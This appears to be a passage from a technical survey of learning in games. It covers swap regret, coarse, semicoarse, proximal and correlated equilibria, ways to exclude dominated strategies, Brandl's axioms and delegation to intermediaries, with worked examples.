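Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published the standard efficient method for reducing swap regret in 2007. It runs one copy of an external-regret algorithm for each of the player's m strategies, and the copy for strategy r learns what to play in place of r. In each round, the player finds a mixed strategy that stays the same when each strategy is replaced by its copy's output. This mixed strategy is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, as in Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof. The player's swap regret is then at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

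If every copy uses regret matching and payoffs have a range of 1, this sum is at most m√T, compared with √(mT) for external regret alone. The number of rounds needed to guarantee accuracy ε rises from m/ε² to m²/ε², or from 14,700 to 44,100 for an accuracy of 0.1 in the Moulin–Vial game. The player must also run m copies and solve a system of m linear equations in every round. Using other algorithms for the copies reduces the dependence on m, but it remains polynomial.

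That is practical for three strategies but not for poker, where a pure strategy specifies a move for every possible situation and the number of strategies is astronomical. Dagan and coauthors, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, found methods that avoid this problem. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, report that these methods can reduce swap regret wherever external regret can be reduced. But according to Piliouras and colleagues, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε roughly squares the number of rounds.

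In games where players choose points from a polytope, such as poker and auctions with private information, swap regret has several competing definitions because a mixed choice can be split into pure strategies in more than one way, and a replacement rule may treat each split differently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose profile swap regret, which uses the split most favorable to the learner. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps it to order √T in two-player games. They also prove that calculating it from a given log is NP-hard, so an outsider cannot efficiently check whether a learner has kept it low.

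Low swap regret also protects a learner from strategic opponents, which may justify the extra difficulty of achieving it. A strategic opponent can exploit common algorithms with low external regret, such as multiplicative weights, by steering what they learn. Braverman and coauthors showed in 2018 that a seller auctioning to a single buyer who uses such an algorithm can take the buyer's entire surplus. Against a learner with vanishing swap regret, the opponent can't earn more in the long run than by openly committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond rationally. In ordinary finite games, only algorithms with vanishing swap regret give this protection.

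### Correlated equilibrium with chaotic play

Even when the record approaches the correlated equilibrium set quickly, the players' behavior may remain unpredictable. Piliouras and colleagues prove this for replicator dynamics, a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. A strategy's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's current average payoff:

> d/dt log p(k) = u(k) − average payoff.

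Integrating both sides from time 0 to time T shows that the total regret for strategy k is log p(k) at time T minus log p(k) at time 0. A probability never exceeds 1, so this regret is at most log(1/p(k)), with p(k) taken at time 0. This bound doesn't depend on T, so average external regret falls at rate 1/T.

When a player has only two strategies, low external regret also implies low swap regret. A replacement rule can only leave play unchanged, always play one of the strategies, or exchange the two, and the regret for exchanging them is the sum of their external regrets. If the player starts with probability 1/2 on each strategy, total swap regret never exceeds 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

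The example has six players with two strategies each, arranged as two identical groups of three. If both groups start with the same mixed strategies, they stay synchronized and reproduce a three-population system that earlier researchers had proved chaotic. Arbitrarily small differences in the starting point then grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. Each player's time-averaged strategy still converges to its part of a Nash equilibrium. The joint record of play converges to a correlated equilibrium that differs from the Nash equilibrium, and neither average shows how erratically the players behave from moment to moment.

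Almost no starting point satisfies exact synchronization. In simulations with initial differences of about 0.00001 between the groups, the players left the chaotic path but did not settle at an equilibrium. Four approached pure strategies while the other two kept cycling, and tiny changes in the starting point determined which four. The chaos is therefore fragile, but the example still shows that fast convergence to correlated equilibrium doesn't imply that play will settle down.

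### Reading a learning log

Suppose two learning algorithms have played the Moulin–Vial game for 1,000 rounds. The log contains (top, left) 900 times, (middle, middle) 60 times and (bottom, right) 40 times. The averages are:

| | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| O | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| B | 2.92 | 2.98 |
| S | 3.28 | 3.22 |
| Average external regret, B − O | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Average swap regret, S − O | 0.08 | 0.12 |
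| Rounds with a strictly dominated strategy | 4% | 6% |

The record is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, and a correlated equilibrium to within 0.12. In 10% of the rounds, one of the players still used a strictly dominated strategy. For a log like this, it is worth checking the following:

1. Which regret does the log report, and for whom? Low external regret supports only a claim about coarse correlated equilibrium, and low swap regret a claim about correlated equilibrium. Either claim requires low regret for every player. If the game has sequential moves or private information, find out which definition of swap regret the authors used.

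2. Does the log preserve the joint record? Separate averages for each player are not enough to calculate O or S. If the log contains mixed strategies, multiply the players' probabilities within each round first and then average over rounds.

3. How large is the average regret compared with the loss from a dominated strategy? Total regret always needs dividing by T. By the earlier bound, a player uses dominated strategies in at most a fraction (S − O)/δ of the rounds. Here δ is 1, so a guarantee of at most 1% would require average swap regret of 0.01, far below the 0.08 and 0.12 in the table.

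4. How much weight lies on dominated strategies? Count it directly when the game is small enough to identify them, and include iteratively dominated ones. In this log, both players use iteratively dominated strategies in all 100 rounds away from (top, left).

5. When did the dominated play occur? If those 100 rounds came at the beginning, the algorithms may have dropped the strategies for good. If they are spread evenly over the log, running the same algorithms for longer may not remove them. Comparing successive blocks of rounds also shows whether the record is still drifting or cycling.

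6. Which algorithms produced the log? For regret matching, multiplicative weights or an algorithm with vanishing swap regret, there are theorems about dominated strategies, though they may take many rounds to apply. For an unknown algorithm with low external regret there are none. In that case, change one opponent's move and rerun the game, since a player following a stored schedule would abandon it at once.

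## Removing dominated strategies from the solution

A coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute, but excluding dominated strategies from it requires extra conditions. Deleting those strategies before solving takes the least computation, while requiring a correlated equilibrium that also avoids weakly dominated strategies takes the most.

### Deleting first and then solving

We can run iterated elimination first and write the coarse constraints only for the game that remains. In the Moulin–Vial game, two rounds leave only (top, left), so the reduced game has a single coarse correlated equilibrium, which gives each player a payoff of 3. This excludes the schemes with payoffs of 4 or 4.5, because they all relied on dominated strategies.

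A coarse correlated equilibrium of the reduced game is also one of the original game. In the original game, a player can also deviate to a deleted strategy r′, but this does not raise the best fixed payoff B. Some mixture of surviving strategies earns more than r′ against every surviving profile of the others. (If the mixture that first dominated r′ contains strategies deleted later, we can replace them with the mixtures that dominate them.) Since the others use only surviving strategies, always playing r′ earns less than this mixture, which earns at most as much as the best surviving strategy.

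Conversely, a coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game that never uses deleted strategies is also one of the reduced game, which keeps only some of the original constraints. Deleting first is therefore equivalent to adding the condition p = 0 for every deleted cell. The resulting set is a face of the original polytope, and it is never empty because the reduced game has a Nash equilibrium. The usual linear program, now smaller, finds a point in it.

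In the game with duplicates, deleting A⁻ and B⁻ leaves two strategies per player, so every remaining coarse correlated equilibrium is also a correlated one. In other games, players may still have a reason to disobey after elimination. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no dominated strategies to delete, so the device that always picks a tie remains a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a player told "rock" would switch to paper.

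### Learning without the full payoff table

Elimination is fast when the payoffs are known. Donald Knuth and coauthors published a cubic-time algorithm for two-player games in 1988, according to *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, by Yuanhao Wang and three coauthors. Elimination is much harder when there are many players and payoffs can only be learned by playing and observing noisy results. A game with 20 players and three strategies each has about 3.5 billion strategy profiles. Wang and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a given strategy survives can require exponentially many samples in the number of players.

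Their algorithm avoids that problem because it never identifies all the surviving strategies, which are also called rationalizable. It finds one surviving profile and then learns without leaving the surviving region:

1. Start from any profile. In each round, every player measures what each of their strategies earns against the others' current choices and switches to the best. A best reply to strategies that survive k rounds of deletion survives at least k + 1, so after L rounds, where L is the number that elimination takes, the whole profile survives. In the Moulin–Vial game, this leads from (bottom, right) to (top, right) and then to (top, left).

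2. Start exponential weights with all the probability on that profile. In each round, the players take turns trying all their strategies while the others keep their current mixed strategies.

3. Use a high learning rate at first, at least 4 ln(1/q)/(Δt) in round t. Here q is a small threshold and Δ is the smallest loss that counts as dominance. While the others play surviving strategies, a dominated strategy falls behind by about Δ per round. After t rounds, its weight relative to the strategy that dominates it is therefore about q⁴. That leaves room for noise, so its probability stays below q, and the same argument applies to the next round. Extra samples in the early rounds keep noise from hiding the difference.

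4. Remove every strategy whose probability in a round is below q, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and average the resulting product distributions over all rounds.

The output is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε. It contains no strategy that elimination would delete if a strategy had to be dominated by at least Δ to be deleted. Strategies dominated by less than Δ may remain. In the Moulin–Vial game, with payoffs divided by 7 to lie between 0 and 1, setting Δ to 1/7 is enough to exclude every strategy except top and left.

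For N players with A strategies each, the number of samples is of order

> LNA/Δ² + NA/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Measuring every profile and then eliminating would take N · A^N/Δ² + A/ε². With 20 players and three strategies, L is at most 40, so the first term is at most 2,400/Δ² instead of about 70 billion/Δ². A version for correlated equilibrium replaces the second term with NA²/min(ε², Δ²).

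Wang and colleagues also give a method that uses an existing equilibrium solver. It first solves a game that contains only the surviving profile from step 1. If a player's best reply to the solution lies outside this small game, the method adds that reply and solves again. A best reply to surviving strategies also survives, so the method never adds a dominated strategy. It calls the solver at most NA times. Neither method lets the user choose which equilibrium to find.

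### Judging strategies by what the opponent actually plays

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) adds a condition on the strategies an equilibrium uses, meaning those with positive probability. A coarse correlated equilibrium is co-undominated if, for every row it uses, no other row does at least as well against every column the equilibrium uses and better against at least one. The same condition must hold with rows and columns swapped.

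This condition rules out any strategy that another pure strategy strictly dominates. Because it compares strategies only against what the opponent plays, it also rules out those that another pure strategy strictly dominates once other dominated strategies are removed. In the Moulin–Vial game, it excludes the bottom row and the middle column, then the middle row and the right column, so only (top, left) is co-undominated.

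A strategy can remain in the solution if only a mixture dominates it. Suppose A gives the row player 4 against left and 0 against right, B gives 0 and 4, and C gives 1 against both, while the column player always gets 0. A coin toss between A and B strictly dominates C, but neither A nor B alone dominates it, even weakly. If the mediator picks (A, left), (B, right), (C, left) and (C, right) with equal probability, the row player gets 2.5 on average by obeying and at most 2 from any fixed strategy. This is a co-undominated coarse correlated equilibrium in which the mediator recommends C half the time.

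The co-undominated equilibria need not form a convex set, let alone a polytope. In a variant of the earlier game, top pays the row player 1 against both columns, bottom pays 1 against left and 0 against right, and the column player always gets 0. Both (bottom, left) and (top, right) are co-undominated, since bottom does as well as top when only left occurs. If the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between them, both columns occur and top weakly dominates bottom, so the mixture is not co-undominated. It is still a correlated equilibrium, because a row player told "bottom" knows that the column player will play left. So correlated equilibria need not be co-undominated, although every Nash equilibrium is.

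One linear program therefore can't describe the whole set. In a small game, we can go through every possible pair of a set of rows in use and a set of columns in use. A 3×3 game has 49 such pairs. For each pair that passes the dominance check, a linear program can find a coarse correlated equilibrium that uses exactly those strategies, if one exists.

Learning can also lead to a co-undominated equilibrium. A learning rule is mean-based if it almost never plays a strategy whose total past payoff is well below another's. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two players use mean-based rules with vanishing regret and their record of play converges to a single distribution, that distribution is a co-undominated coarse correlated equilibrium. If r never does better than another row and does worse against some column that keeps occurring, its deficit grows in proportion to time. The player then almost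 never plays r, so r's share of the record goes to zero. The theorem doesn't apply when the record of play doesn't converge.

First-price auctions show how much this condition can exclude. Kolumbus and Nisan give a coarse correlated equilibrium for two bidders who both value the item at 1. The mediator tells both to bid the same amount, chosen with equal probability from 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, so the average price is only about 0.46. Obeying earns each bidder about 0.271. If bids are in whole cents, the best fixed bid is 0.47, which earns 0.265. But against these four bids, 0.01 weakly dominates 0, because 0.01 beats a bid of 0 while 0 only ties it, and both bids lose to the other three. Once 0 is removed for both bidders, the same argument excludes 0.46, then 0.64, then 0.73.

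In a co-undominated equilibrium, the bidder with the higher value therefore bids within two minimum bid increments of the lower value. The price is then close to the second-highest value, as it is in a correlated equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that multiplicative weights leads to this outcome even without the assumption that play converges.

Second-price auctions, where the winner pays the other's bid, turn out differently. In a simulation with two multiplicative-weights bidders whose values were 1 and 0.5, the high bidder won almost every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average. The low bidder often bid below 0.5, although bidding 0.5 weakly dominates every lower bid. The high bidder soon bid more than 0.5 every time, so all of the low bidder's bids earned zero. The co-undominated condition allows such low bids because they earn as much as a bid of 0.5 against the bids the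 opponent actually makes.

### The extra constraints that gradient methods satisfy

Projected gradient ascent is a common no-regret method that is not mean-based. A player moves their mixed strategy a small step in the direction in which the expected payoff rises fastest, and then moves to the nearest valid mixed strategy. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, show that the record of play from this method satisfies more than the coarse constraints. In a semicoarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains from either of these deviations:

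- **Subset deviation.** Choose a group of strategies, but not all of them. On hearing one in the group, play a strategy from outside it, each with equal probability. Otherwise obey.
- **Cycle deviation.** Arrange two or more strategies in a ring. On hearing one of them, play one of its two neighbors with probability 1/2 each. Otherwise obey. With only two strategies, this exchanges them.

If the group in a subset deviation contains every strategy except d, the player always plays d, so the semicoarse constraints include the coarse ones. All these deviations depend only on the player's own recommendation, so every correlated equilibrium satisfies the semicoarse constraints. The semicoarse set therefore lies between the correlated and coarse sets.

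Each of these deviations shifts the player's mixed strategy along the gradient of some smooth function h. If the player is moving in the direction of rising payoffs, the rate of gain from the deviation equals the rate at which h changes. The total gain is therefore the total change in h, which is bounded, so the average gain over time goes to zero.

The semicoarse set is a polytope, but it soon has too many constraints to list as strategies are added. A player with three strategies has ten constraints, and a player with ten strategies has more than 557,000. Ahunbay and Bichler add extra variables to get an equivalent linear program, which needs only 370 variables and 201 constraints for a 10×10 game. Their equivalent dual program behaves better in numerical solvers.

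The semicoarse constraints eliminate some dominated strategies completely. In one of the paper's examples, the row player always gets 0, and the column player gets 1 at (top, left) and (bottom, right) and 0 elsewhere, so the middle column always gives the column player 0. A coarse correlated equilibrium can still recommend middle half the time. A semicoarse equilibrium never recommends it, because a column player told to play middle would gain 1/2 on average by choosing left or right with equal probability, whatever the row player does. Semicoarse equilibria likewise never recommend a strategy that is strictly dominated by an equal mixture of all the player's other strategies.

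If a pure strategy d strictly dominates r′, a player who swaps them does better whenever the mediator recommends r′ and worse whenever it recommends d. In a semicoarse equilibrium, the mediator can therefore recommend r′ only if it also sometimes recommends d. In the Moulin–Vial game, this rules out the scheme that splits the probability between (middle, middle) and (bottom, right), because the mediator would recommend bottom but never top. In the game with duplicates, A⁻ can be no more likely than A, and B⁻ no more likely than B, so each player uses dominated strategies at most half the time.

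Moulin and Vial's original device, which picks each diagonal cell with probability 1/3, is still a semicoarse equilibrium. If the row player exchanges top and bottom, the gain of 2 at (bottom, right) cancels the loss of 2 at (top, left). Playing top or middle with equal probability when told "bottom" earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2, the same as bottom. The other deviations lower the row player's payoff, and the same holds for the column player. Two-thirds of the device's draws contain a dominated strategy.

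The July 2026 example mentioned earlier, from *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, is another semicoarse equilibrium with a strictly dominated strategy. The game is symmetric and has these payoffs for the row player:

| | A | A⁻ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **A⁻** | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mediator picks (A, A) and (C, C) with probability 0.4 each and (A⁻, A⁻) with probability 0.2. Playing A when told "A⁻" would gain 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. None of the ten semicoarse deviations makes only that change, and the losses from their other changes are larger. Exchanging A and A⁻ gains 0.04 but loses 0.08. Drawing A or C when told "A⁻" gains 0.02 from the draws of A but loses 0.08 from the draws of C. All the other deviations lose at least 0.24.

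The semicoarse set also depends on how we list the strategies, because the deviations use equal draws. Adding an exact copy of a strategy changes which mixtures count as equal draws, and so can change the equilibrium set. This doesn't happen with correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. Ahunbay and Bichler prove that in first-price auctions with at least three bidders who share the highest value, every semicoarse equilibrium uses only pure Nash equilibria. With two such bidders and evenly spaced bids, a semicoarse equilibrium can be far from a Nash equilibrium. When Ahunbay and Bichler spaced the lower bids more closely, their numerical solutions moved near the Nash outcome.

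### Proximal correlated equilibrium

Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, extend the guarantee for gradient methods to a larger family of deviations. Each deviation comes from a function f that assigns a cost, possibly infinite, to every mixed strategy. It replaces the current mixed strategy x with a strategy x′ that minimizes

> f(x′) + ½‖x′ − x‖²,

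the cost of x′ plus half its squared distance from x. If f is zero at one strategy and infinite everywhere else, the player always moves to that strategy, as in a coarse deviation. A proximal correlated equilibrium is a distribution over mixed strategies from which no deviation in this family gains.

The proof follows the minimum value of this expression, M(x), as the player learns. Each gradient step of size η satisfies

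> η · (gain from the deviation in round t) ≤ M(x at round t) − M(x at round t + 1) + η²G²/2,

where G bounds the size of the payoff gradient. When we add this up over T rounds, the intermediate values of M cancel. M can change by at most D²/2 overall, where D is the largest distance between two mixed strategies. With η = D/(G√T), the total gain is at most DG√T, the same as the standard bound on external regret. Gradient methods therefore satisfy these extra constraints at no additional cost.

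Piliouras and colleagues treat proximal and semicoarse equilibrium as the same concept, but the proximal conditions are stricter under Cai and colleagues' definition. For instance, f can be zero at every pure strategy except A⁻ and infinite everywhere else. The resulting deviation doesn't change the strategy of a player told to play A or C. A⁻ is equally far from A and C, and the definition allows either choice, so the deviation can send A⁻ to A. In the July example, this deviation gains the player 0.04, so the distribution is a semicoarse equilibrium but not a proximal one.

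The same construction works for any recommendation and any alternative. So if the mediator recommends only pure strategies, proximal and correlated equilibrium are identical, and both exclude strictly dominated strategies. But gradient methods usually produce mixed strategies. Converting these into a joint distribution over pure profiles preserves the semicoarse constraints but may not preserve the stricter proximal ones.

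### Requiring a correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium excludes every strategy that iterated strict dominance removes, as shown earlier. The set of correlated equilibria is still a polytope, but learning algorithms need low swap regret to reach it.

Correlated equilibrium reliably excludes iteratively dominated strategies only when the solution is exact. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Wu, Xu and Yao that an approximate correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of such strategies unless the permitted error is of order 2^−A, where A is the number of strategies per player. For 20 strategies, that is about one millionth. Iterated elimination is therefore worth running first, even when solving for a correlated equilibrium. It discards no exact solutions and prevents numerical error from reintroducing the deleted strategies.

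Weakly dominated strategies can appear even in exact solutions, as (bottom, left) did when the column player preferred left. One way to exclude them is to delete all weakly dominated strategies once and solve for a correlated equilibrium of the remaining game. Some mixture of the remaining strategies does at least as well as each deleted one, so the solution is also a correlated equilibrium of the original game. The solutions found this way still form a nonempty polytope. Repeating the deletion is riskier because, with weak dominance, the result can depend on the order of deletion.

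*Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) instead refines the equilibrium concept by supposing that the mediator sometimes makes mistakes. Obeying the mediator must remain optimal for some pattern of arbitrarily rare mistakes that gives every strategy profile positive probability. A row player told "bottom" then can't be certain that the column player will play left, so top is strictly better. In general, a weakly dominated strategy is strictly worse than the strategy that dominates it once every profile has positive probability. The resulting set is a finite union of convex sets, so a single linear program may not describe it.

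### Why strict coarse inequalities do not help

Requiring a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, in which O is greater than B for every player, does not always remove dominated strategies. In the game with duplicates and a penalty of 1/3, O exceeds B by 1/6 for players who use only dominated strategies.

Piliouras and colleagues give another example. Two players each choose one of two prizes worth 1, and a prize pays only if the other player doesn't choose it too. Each player can also take a private bonus of ε, so leaving the bonus is strictly dominated. Suppose ε is less than 1/2, and a coin toss assigns the players different prizes and tells both to leave the bonus. Obeying earns 1, while always choosing the same prize and taking the bonus earns 1/2 + ε on average. Piliouras and colleagues also prove that the coarse polytope of such a game has at least one vertex that puts all its probability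 on dominated strategies, so a solver that returns only vertices can still return dominated strategies.

Strictness also excludes the wrong outcomes. In a Nash equilibrium, O = B, so no Nash equilibrium is strong. In the Moulin–Vial game, the condition excludes (top, left) but allows Moulin and Vial's device. If a game has a strong equilibrium, mixing a little of it into any other coarse correlated equilibrium produces another strong one, so there are strong equilibria arbitrarily close to every coarse correlated equilibrium, including those with the most dominated play.

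Requiring a fixed margin, O ≥ B + μ, lowers the earlier bound on the probability of dominated play from (S − B)/δ to (S − B − μ)/δ. But the bound reaches zero only when μ equals S − B, the whole value of information, and then O = S, which is the condition for correlated equilibrium.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it excludes | Polytope? | How to find a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, then solve for a coarse correlated equilibrium | All iteratively strictly dominated strategies | Yes | Elimination, then a linear program |
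| Rationalizable learning | Strategies that elimination removes with losses of at least Δ | Finds one point only | Repeated play or an existing solver |
| Co-undominated coarse correlated equilibrium | Strategies that a pure strategy weakly dominates against the opponent's actual play | Not always | A search over the strategies in use, or mean-based learning if it converges |
| Semicoarse correlated equilibrium | Some strictly dominated strategies, and any recommended without the pure strategies that strictly dominate them | Yes | A linear program with extra variables, or gradient ascent |
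| Proximal correlated equilibrium, pure recommendations only | All iteratively strictly dominated strategies | Yes, the same set as correlated equilibrium | The linear program for correlated equilibrium |
| Strong coarse correlated equilibrium | Every Nash equilibrium, but not dominated strategies | No | A linear program that maximizes the margin |
| Correlated equilibrium | All iteratively strictly dominated strategies | Yes | A linear program, or learning with low swap regret |
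| Correlated equilibrium after one round of weak deletion | Weakly dominated strategies and iteratively strictly dominated ones | Yes | Deletion, then a linear program |
| Correlated perfect equilibrium | Weakly dominated strategies and iteratively strictly dominated ones | Not always | A check that obedience survives rare mistakes |

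## Choosing a concept: commitment, obedience and the experimental evidence

Which condition to test depends on when players can last change their actions, what they know by then, and what the others do if someone refuses to take part.

| Situation | Condition to test |
|---|---|
| Players choose independently, with no shared signal | Nash equilibrium |
| Players hear recommendations and can disobey them | Correlated equilibrium |
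| Players accept or refuse a device before it draws, and the others stay bound if one refuses | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Players hand their moves to an intermediary that can punish anyone who refuses | Each player expects at least their security level |

### Binding oneself before the draw

Moulin and Vial's concept suits players who can commit, and Ray and Sen Gupta have defended it on that basis. *Improving Abatement Levels and Welfare by Coarse Correlation in an Environmental Game* (Dokka, Moulin and colleagues, 2019) describes the device as an independent agency that works with all countries to cut emissions. A country may refuse and set its own emissions, but it gains nothing by doing so if the others take part.

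That freedom must end before the draw. In the abatement-maximizing scheme described earlier, the country picked by the coin toss to do all the abating gets a payoff of only about 0.025. It could get 0.083 by abating only 1/6, so it would break the agreement if it could. Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2020) concede in *Equilibrium Design by Coarse Correlation in Quadratic Games* that they can't point to a precise real example of such a mediator, though they see the same spirit of commitment in the 1992 UN climate convention.

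Either someone else must make the players' moves for them, or disobedience must carry a penalty large enough to deter it. Keeping the recommendation secret until the last moment is not enough, because players who make their own moves must see it before they act.

Under a binding arrangement, a dominated recommendation can be worth accepting. At (bottom, right) in the Moulin–Vial game, the row player gives up 2 by not playing top, which raises the column player's payoff from 1 to 7. At (middle, middle), the column player does the same for the row player. By contrast, the minus signs in the game with duplicates lower the players' payoffs and benefit nobody. Players with no better offer would still accept an arrangement that included them, but a mediator acting in the players' interest would have no reason to include them.

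The coarse condition also assumes that the others stay bound when one player refuses, but many contracts take effect only if everyone signs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract of this kind could bind both players to cooperate, because a player who refused would face a defector and get 1 instead of 2. Yet mutual cooperation is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because under the coarse condition a player who refuses can defect against someone who still cooperates. The condition is therefore too strict for such contracts, which should instead be compared with what players would get if the contract did not take effect.

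### Deciding after the recommendation

If players can reconsider after hearing the recommendation, only a correlated equilibrium is self-enforcing. Aumann defended this concept for rational players who share a prior, with or without a mediator.

The common prior is the assumption most open to doubt. Forges and Ray, citing a 1987 result by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, explain that without it, common knowledge of rationality leads to correlated rationalizability, which allows the strategies that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated ones. Someone who rejects the common prior therefore has a reason to use iterated elimination, but not coarse correlated equilibrium, which may include strategies that elimination removes.

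Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, and more recently Piliouras and colleagues, have criticized the coarse set as a prediction of what learners do. Players in repeated play make no binding commitment, so each can drop a bad strategy in the next round. These researchers' results on learning showed that whether players do so depends on the learning rule as well as on its regret guarantee. This criticism does not apply to using the coarse test for players who have bound themselves.

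### Brandl's axioms

In July 2026, Brandl asked which general principles lead to each concept. In this approach, a solution concept is a rule that selects a set of joint distributions for every finite game with a given set of players. We can think of the selected distributions as those a mediator could get the players to follow. Four axioms apply to both correlated concepts:

- **Totality.** The rule selects something in every game. A rule that allowed only pure Nash equilibria would fail in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't.
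- **Convexity.** The rule also selects any lottery over distributions it selects. If it selects (F, F) and (B, B) in the Battle of the Sexes, it must select a coin toss between them. Nash equilibrium fails this axiom.
- **Continuity.** A distribution selected in a sequence of games is also selected in the game they approach. If choosing A is acceptable whenever A pays slightly more than B, it is still acceptable when they pay the same.
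- **Consistency.** A distribution selected in two games with the same strategies is also selected in any weighted average of them. Suppose the players don't know whether they face Apt's Battle of the Sexes or a version with their preferences swapped. Meeting at F is an equilibrium in both, so the rule must still select it when each player expects 1.5 from meeting at either place.

The other axioms have a weaker and a stronger form. Rationality forbids recommending any strategy, such as bottom in the Moulin–Vial game, that another pure strategy strictly dominates. Weak rationality requires only that a strictly dominant strategy have positive probability, so players in the Prisoner's Dilemma must defect at least some of the time.

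Consequentialism concerns duplicate strategies, which give every player the same payoffs. When we add a duplicate, the mediator may split the original strategy's probability between the two, but only in proportions that don't depend on what the other players are told. Strong consequentialism removes this restriction.

Brandl proves that correlated equilibrium is the only concept that satisfies the four shared axioms as well as consequentialism and rationality. He also proves that coarse correlated equilibrium is the only one if strong consequentialism replaces consequentialism and weak rationality replaces rationality.

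### Why duplicates separate the two concepts

Brandl illustrates the difference with a game in which the column player always gets 0. The row player gets 1 from top against left and from bottom against right, and 0 otherwise. The mediator always recommends top to the row player and tosses a fair coin to choose which column to recommend. Top and bottom both earn the row player 1/2 on average, so obeying is optimal and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

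Now add an exact copy of top. Here are two ways to divide its probability:

| | Same proportions: left, right | Different proportions: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6 |
| **copy of top** | 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/3 |
| **bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With the same proportions, the column player is equally likely to go left or right after either recommendation, so the player has no reason to disobey. If the proportions differ, a player told to use the copy knows that the column player will go right and would get 1 instead of 0 by playing bottom, so the distribution is no longer a correlated equilibrium. It is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, because obeying and the best fixed strategy both earn 1/2, as before.

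Strong consequentialism therefore requires players to ignore what they can infer about the others from a recommendation. That makes sense if they committed themselves before hearing it.

It also brings in dominated strategies, as we can see by averaging this game with another one. The row player's payoffs against left and right are:

| | First game | Second game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
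| **copy of top** | 1, 0 | −3, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1/2 |

A concept that satisfies strong consequentialism selects the division with different proportions in the first game. That distribution is a correlated equilibrium of the second game, because the mediator recommends the copy only with right, where all three rows give a payoff of 0. Brandl shows that any concept satisfying either list of axioms must include every correlated equilibrium, so the concept selects the distribution there too. By consistency, it must then select the distribution in the average game. But the mediator recommends the copy a third of the time, and bottom strictly dominates the copy in that game. Therefore, no concept can combine strong consequentialism with full rationality and the four shared axioms. Coarse correlated equilibrium satisfies only the weaker rationality axiom, as the 3×2 game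 discussed earlier also shows.

The same example shows that deleting strictly dominated strategies before solving for a coarse correlated equilibrium violates consistency. Neither of the two original games has a strictly dominated strategy, so deletion changes nothing and the distribution remains a solution of both. But deletion removes the copy from the average game, so the distribution is no longer a solution there.

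The theorems don't establish which axioms fit a given situation, so an analyst still has to find out whether the players can reconsider. They also don't help in choosing among the equilibria in a set. Consistency and convexity require the set to include so many distributions that they rule out refinements, including those meant to remove weakly dominated strategies. Brandl leaves open whether either theorem needs continuity and whether the coarse theorem needs convexity. It is also unknown whether only Nash and correlated equilibrium satisfy the first theorem's remaining axioms when convexity is dropped.

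### Handing the choice to an intermediary

An intermediary with more power can sustain more outcomes. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, study players who let a cartel, a platform or an AI agent act for them. If one player refuses, the intermediary can direct everyone else to push that player's payoff as low as possible. An outcome then only has to be individually rational, meaning that each player expects at least their security level.

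In the Moulin–Vial game the security level is 2.5. The intermediary could therefore pick (middle, middle) 90% of the time and (bottom, right) 10% of the time. This gives the row player 6.5 and the column player exactly 2.5, and a column player who refused could be held to the same 2.5. The coarse constraints would allow (middle, middle) at most 75% of the time in such a scheme.

Even this much power sometimes leaves only one outcome. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that this happens exactly when we can multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant so that some profile meets three conditions:

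1. Every player gets 0 at the profile.
2. Each player can guarantee at least 0 by playing their part of it.
3. The players' total payoff is negative at every other profile.

These conditions are sufficient because, if the intermediary ever picked another profile, the expected total would be negative. At least one player would then expect less than 0 and could guarantee 0 by refusing.

Their example is a parking game, here with numbers added. Two drivers each either pay 10 to park or park illegally at one of three places on a circular road. An inspector starts at a random place, goes around the circle and gives a ticket of 25 to the first illegally parked driver found. If both park illegally, the better-placed driver gets the ticket with probability 1/3 and expects to lose about 8.3, which is less than 10, so paying is not a dominant strategy. But the drivers lose 25 in total if both park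 illegally and 35 if only one does, compared with 20 if both pay. Under any scheme that involves illegal parking, at least one driver therefore expects to lose more than 10 and would rather pay. Paying becomes dominant only if the ticket is above 30, but any ticket above 20 is enough to leave both paying as the only outcome.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also show when a pure profile is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The test uses the difference, at every other profile, between each player's payoff and what they would get by switching to their strategy in the pure profile. A single set of positive weights on the players must make the weighted sum of these differences negative at all the other profiles. The Moulin–Vial game fails this test for (top, left). The differences are 6 and −2 at (middle, middle) and −2 and 6 at (bottom, right), and no positive weights make both sums negative.

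Suppose two players compete in a contest for a prize worth 1. Each gets a share proportional to their effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. In the only coarse correlated equilibrium, both choose an effort of 1/4. Both would gain by agreeing to exert less effort, but no correlation device could get them both to accept such an agreement without punishing refusal.

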